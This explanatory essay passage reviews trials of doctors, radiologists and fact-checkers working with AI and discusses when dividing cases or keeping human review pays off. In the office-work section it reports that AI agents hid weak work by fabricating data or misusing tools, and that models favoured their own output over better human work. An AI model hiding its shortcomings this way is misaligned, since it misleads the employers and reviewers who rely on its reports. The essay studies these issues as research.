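The first row comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw answers with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

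Physicians did much better with CORA's help than in their own first answers. The 87.5 per cent for CORA alone is calculated from the published counts, which imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians ended up wrong in 67 of those 644, mostly because they kept a wrong first answer after seeing CORA's right one. They were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong.

The catch rate was therefore 34 per cent and the false correction rate about 10 per cent, so the break-even accuracy was 76 per cent. CORA's accuracy was well above that, and the physicians would have scored about 5 points higher if they had accepted every answer.

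The cited sources helped physicians recognise good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did.

The other two rows come from Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy clinicians worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians improved whether they or the AI analysed the case first. The AI working alone scored slightly higher than the clinicians working with it, but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the clinicians made its work worse.

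The workflow seems to have mattered. In a 2024 trial with the same cases, physicians using an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than physicians without it, whose median score was 74 per cent. The model alone had a median score of 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial on managing patients' care in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but made them slower. As in the 2024 trial, physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

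An AI that gives a second opinion may be less independent than it looks. In Everett and colleagues' trial, when the AI saw the clinician's answers first, its supposedly separate analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with only 3 per cent when the AI went first. A clinician who takes this agreement as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion again.

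In these trials, someone had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of diagnosis. The AI was scored only on the rest, so none of the trials shows that a hospital could do without the doctor.

### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists

Doctors who know something that the AI doesn't should be able to improve on its answers. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. The researchers used the pooled opinions of five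 experienced specialists as the right answers.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer, but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

A statistical formula combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided judgement would have beaten 86 per cent of the radiologists. In practice, the predictions helped when they gave high confidence that a disease was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

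Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. In the model that fitted best, leaving out a constant, a radiologist's estimate changed like this:

log odds after = 0.87 × log odds before + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Someone using the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI's prediction added to their own reading.

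Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40 per cent. The AI also predicts 40 per cent, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 40 per cent. But a prediction of 40 per cent is six times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. If she treated it as separate evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 80 per cent. With the weights in the formula, she would raise it to about 53 per cent.

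When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, seeing it made radiologists more inclined to report disease, although combining the evidence correctly would have made them less inclined to. Giving the AI's predictions too little weight limited the damage in those cases, but it also lost much of the benefit when the predictions were confident and right.

### Dividing the cases instead of reviewing them all

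An employer can avoid some of these mistakes by giving each case either to the AI or to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to divide the cases and tests the result on fact-checking.

The participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80 per cent of the statements given a probability of 80 per cent were true.

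If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person decides after seeing x, she is right with probability V(x), which the researchers measured. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide when its chance of being right is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the other cases.

A person who made perfect use of the AI's answer would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy it. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only where people use the AI's answers imperfectly. The first stage of the experiment, with 1,501 participants, showed where they did so.

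| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right if it decides | Person right after seeing the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI gave a probability between about 33 and 69 per cent, and worse outside that range. In the second stage, new participants tried several ways of dividing the work. The times include statements the AI decided, which took people no time.

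| Who decides | Accuracy | Person's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

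Having people decide every case with the AI's help was slightly less accurate than letting the AI decide alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either and took less than half the time of a full review. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, since the probability is not very informative when the AI is unsure. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing correctly which cases to give to people and which to leave to the AI. Dividing sentences this way also improved the results of Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

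People fell short mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by about 1.7 points, while getting them to give the AI more weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

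#### With a better AI

The same method can predict results for a better AI, because it requires only the new AI's probabilities and existing measurements of how people respond to AI probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. The best division of the work would still give people 13.9 per cent of the statements, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. If people reviewed every statement and saw Sol's probability for each, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

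Nobody has tested these predictions on people. They rest on the assumption that a person responds to a probability of 60 per cent from Sol just as she did to one from GPT-4o, but she might trust the newer model more. Sol's score also understates its accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

#### When errors have different costs

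In fact-checking, accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one counted as equally serious errors. For the X-rays, the best division of cases between the AI and radiologists also depended on the cost of a missed disease and the cost of the radiologist's time, which was about $10 a patient. If a missed disease cost less than $100, it was best for the AI to decide almost every case. As that cost rose, the radiologists' share grew to about half, and in most of those cases they did best without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best division would have given them far more cases to decide with the AI's help.

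The best division of work between radiologists and AI could reduce harm from wrong decisions and save about $5 of a radiologist's time per patient, compared with radiologists working alone. These calculations cover one disease at a time, but a patient may have several.

#### Mammography screening

Some breast-cancer screening already uses AI to divide up the cases, though radiologists still read all of them. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read those with the highest risk, instead of the usual two for every image. The radiologists could also see where the AI had marked suspicious areas.

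Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The AI both decided how much human attention each image received and pointed to what might be wrong, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two roles. The trial also had no group in which the AI read images alone. It is good evidence that a screening programme can safely reduce human checking, but it provides little evidence about removing that checking altogether.

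#### What an agent would need

To divide cases in this way, an employer needs a confidence score that is reliably lower when the AI is wrong, and past cases with known answers to check it against. An agent that reconciles invoices could provide such a score for each match. The score is harder to interpret for a 30-step task, because the agent may miss a mistake and still report high confidence in every later step. An employer who automates the high-confidence cases no longer reviews them, so someone should still check a random sample of them for errors.

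### From chess to office work

Chess is the usual example of a human-computer partnership that stopped giving an advantage. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any mixture of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, took this as evidence that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player.

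Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. The programs still make mistakes, but few people can recognise them during a game. The catch rate in the break-even condition has therefore fallen towards zero, while people still spoil some good moves.

However, chess is an unusually simple case because both partners see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An accountant may know that a supplier has just reissued an invoice, which the agent could not work out however skilled it was at matching. Her advantage comes from this information, so it can survive even if the agent becomes much better at the task than she is.

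In 2025, agents were well short of fully automating most office work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 professionals with four agent systems on 16 tasks covering data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents tried to solve nearly everything by writing code, even visual tasks such as design, which people normally do in a graphical program, looking at the result as they work.

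The agents' work was lower in quality, and they often hid its shortcomings by making up data or misusing advanced tools. Under full automation, an employer might mistake such work for a finished job. A reviewer could improve it a great deal, but would have to find out which data were real, and an invented figure in a tidy table is easy to miss.

These agents date from 2025, and newer ones probably leave less to correct. But much office work, unlike fact-checking or answering a set of dermatology questions, has no single right answer. A person can improve one part of a report and keep the rest, as in the creation tasks on which human-AI combinations did better in the 2024 meta-analysis.

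The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer can't rely on the same model to review the work. But Epoch AI did not test how much a supervisor would have improved the results. With expert feedback, only about one in five of the failed Upwork jobs passed.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An employer may have good reasons to keep a person involved even when that person lowers average accuracy. Most obviously, a few errors may do most of the harm.

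Suppose the invoice agent assigns every match a 99.5 per cent probability of being correct. Checking a match takes £2 of the accountant's time. She catches 40 per cent of errors but spoils 5 per cent of correct entries, and each spoiled entry costs £50 to fix, so a check costs about £4.50 in total. If a wrong match loses the whole payment, her check prevents an average loss of 20p on a £100 invoice and £100 on a £50,000 invoice. She should check invoices above about £2,250 and leave the rest, even though the agent's confidence is the same for all of them.

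Rare disasters are also hard to measure. Everett and colleagues analysed 254 cases. Even if a trial of that size had no catastrophic errors, the true rate could still be about 1 in 85. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cases without a catastrophic error. An AI can therefore perform very well on average in every published trial and still be too dangerous to make some decisions unsupervised.

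A person wouldn't necessarily prevent the disasters, because people probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and they make serious mistakes of their own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians had fewer very low scores when they used the AI. The case for human review is strongest where an action can't be undone and the person can check it without relying on the agent's own account.

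A separate reason is that many people want a human to make the final decision about a diagnosis or a prison sentence, and to take responsibility for it. In the United States, the AI tools that regulators have approved for clinical decisions usually support a clinician rather than act alone. Requiring a human to make every decision can reduce accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people made every decision with the AI's help than under the best division of cases, and the predicted gap with GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points.

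A society could reasonably accept the drawbacks of human supervision, but it should get some benefit in return. A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve each of the AI's diagnoses carries the blame for errors she had no real chance to find. Patients would be better served if she had time to examine each case she approves, even if she approved fewer.

People also supply values that the system does not have. An AI can estimate the probability of a disease, but someone has to decide how high it must be to justify further tests. From the radiologists' choices, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists typically considered a needless follow-up about half as bad as a missed disease. With those values, a patient should have a follow-up whenever the probability is above one third. An AI that picked the likelier answer would recommend a follow-up only above one half, and would leave out many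 patients whom the radiologists would have wanted to see again.

A hospital can fix this by setting the threshold once, without reviewing every X-ray. That works for values that people can state in advance, but the users in the web-agent experiments who cared about the brand of toothpaste realized it only when they saw the agent about to buy the wrong one.
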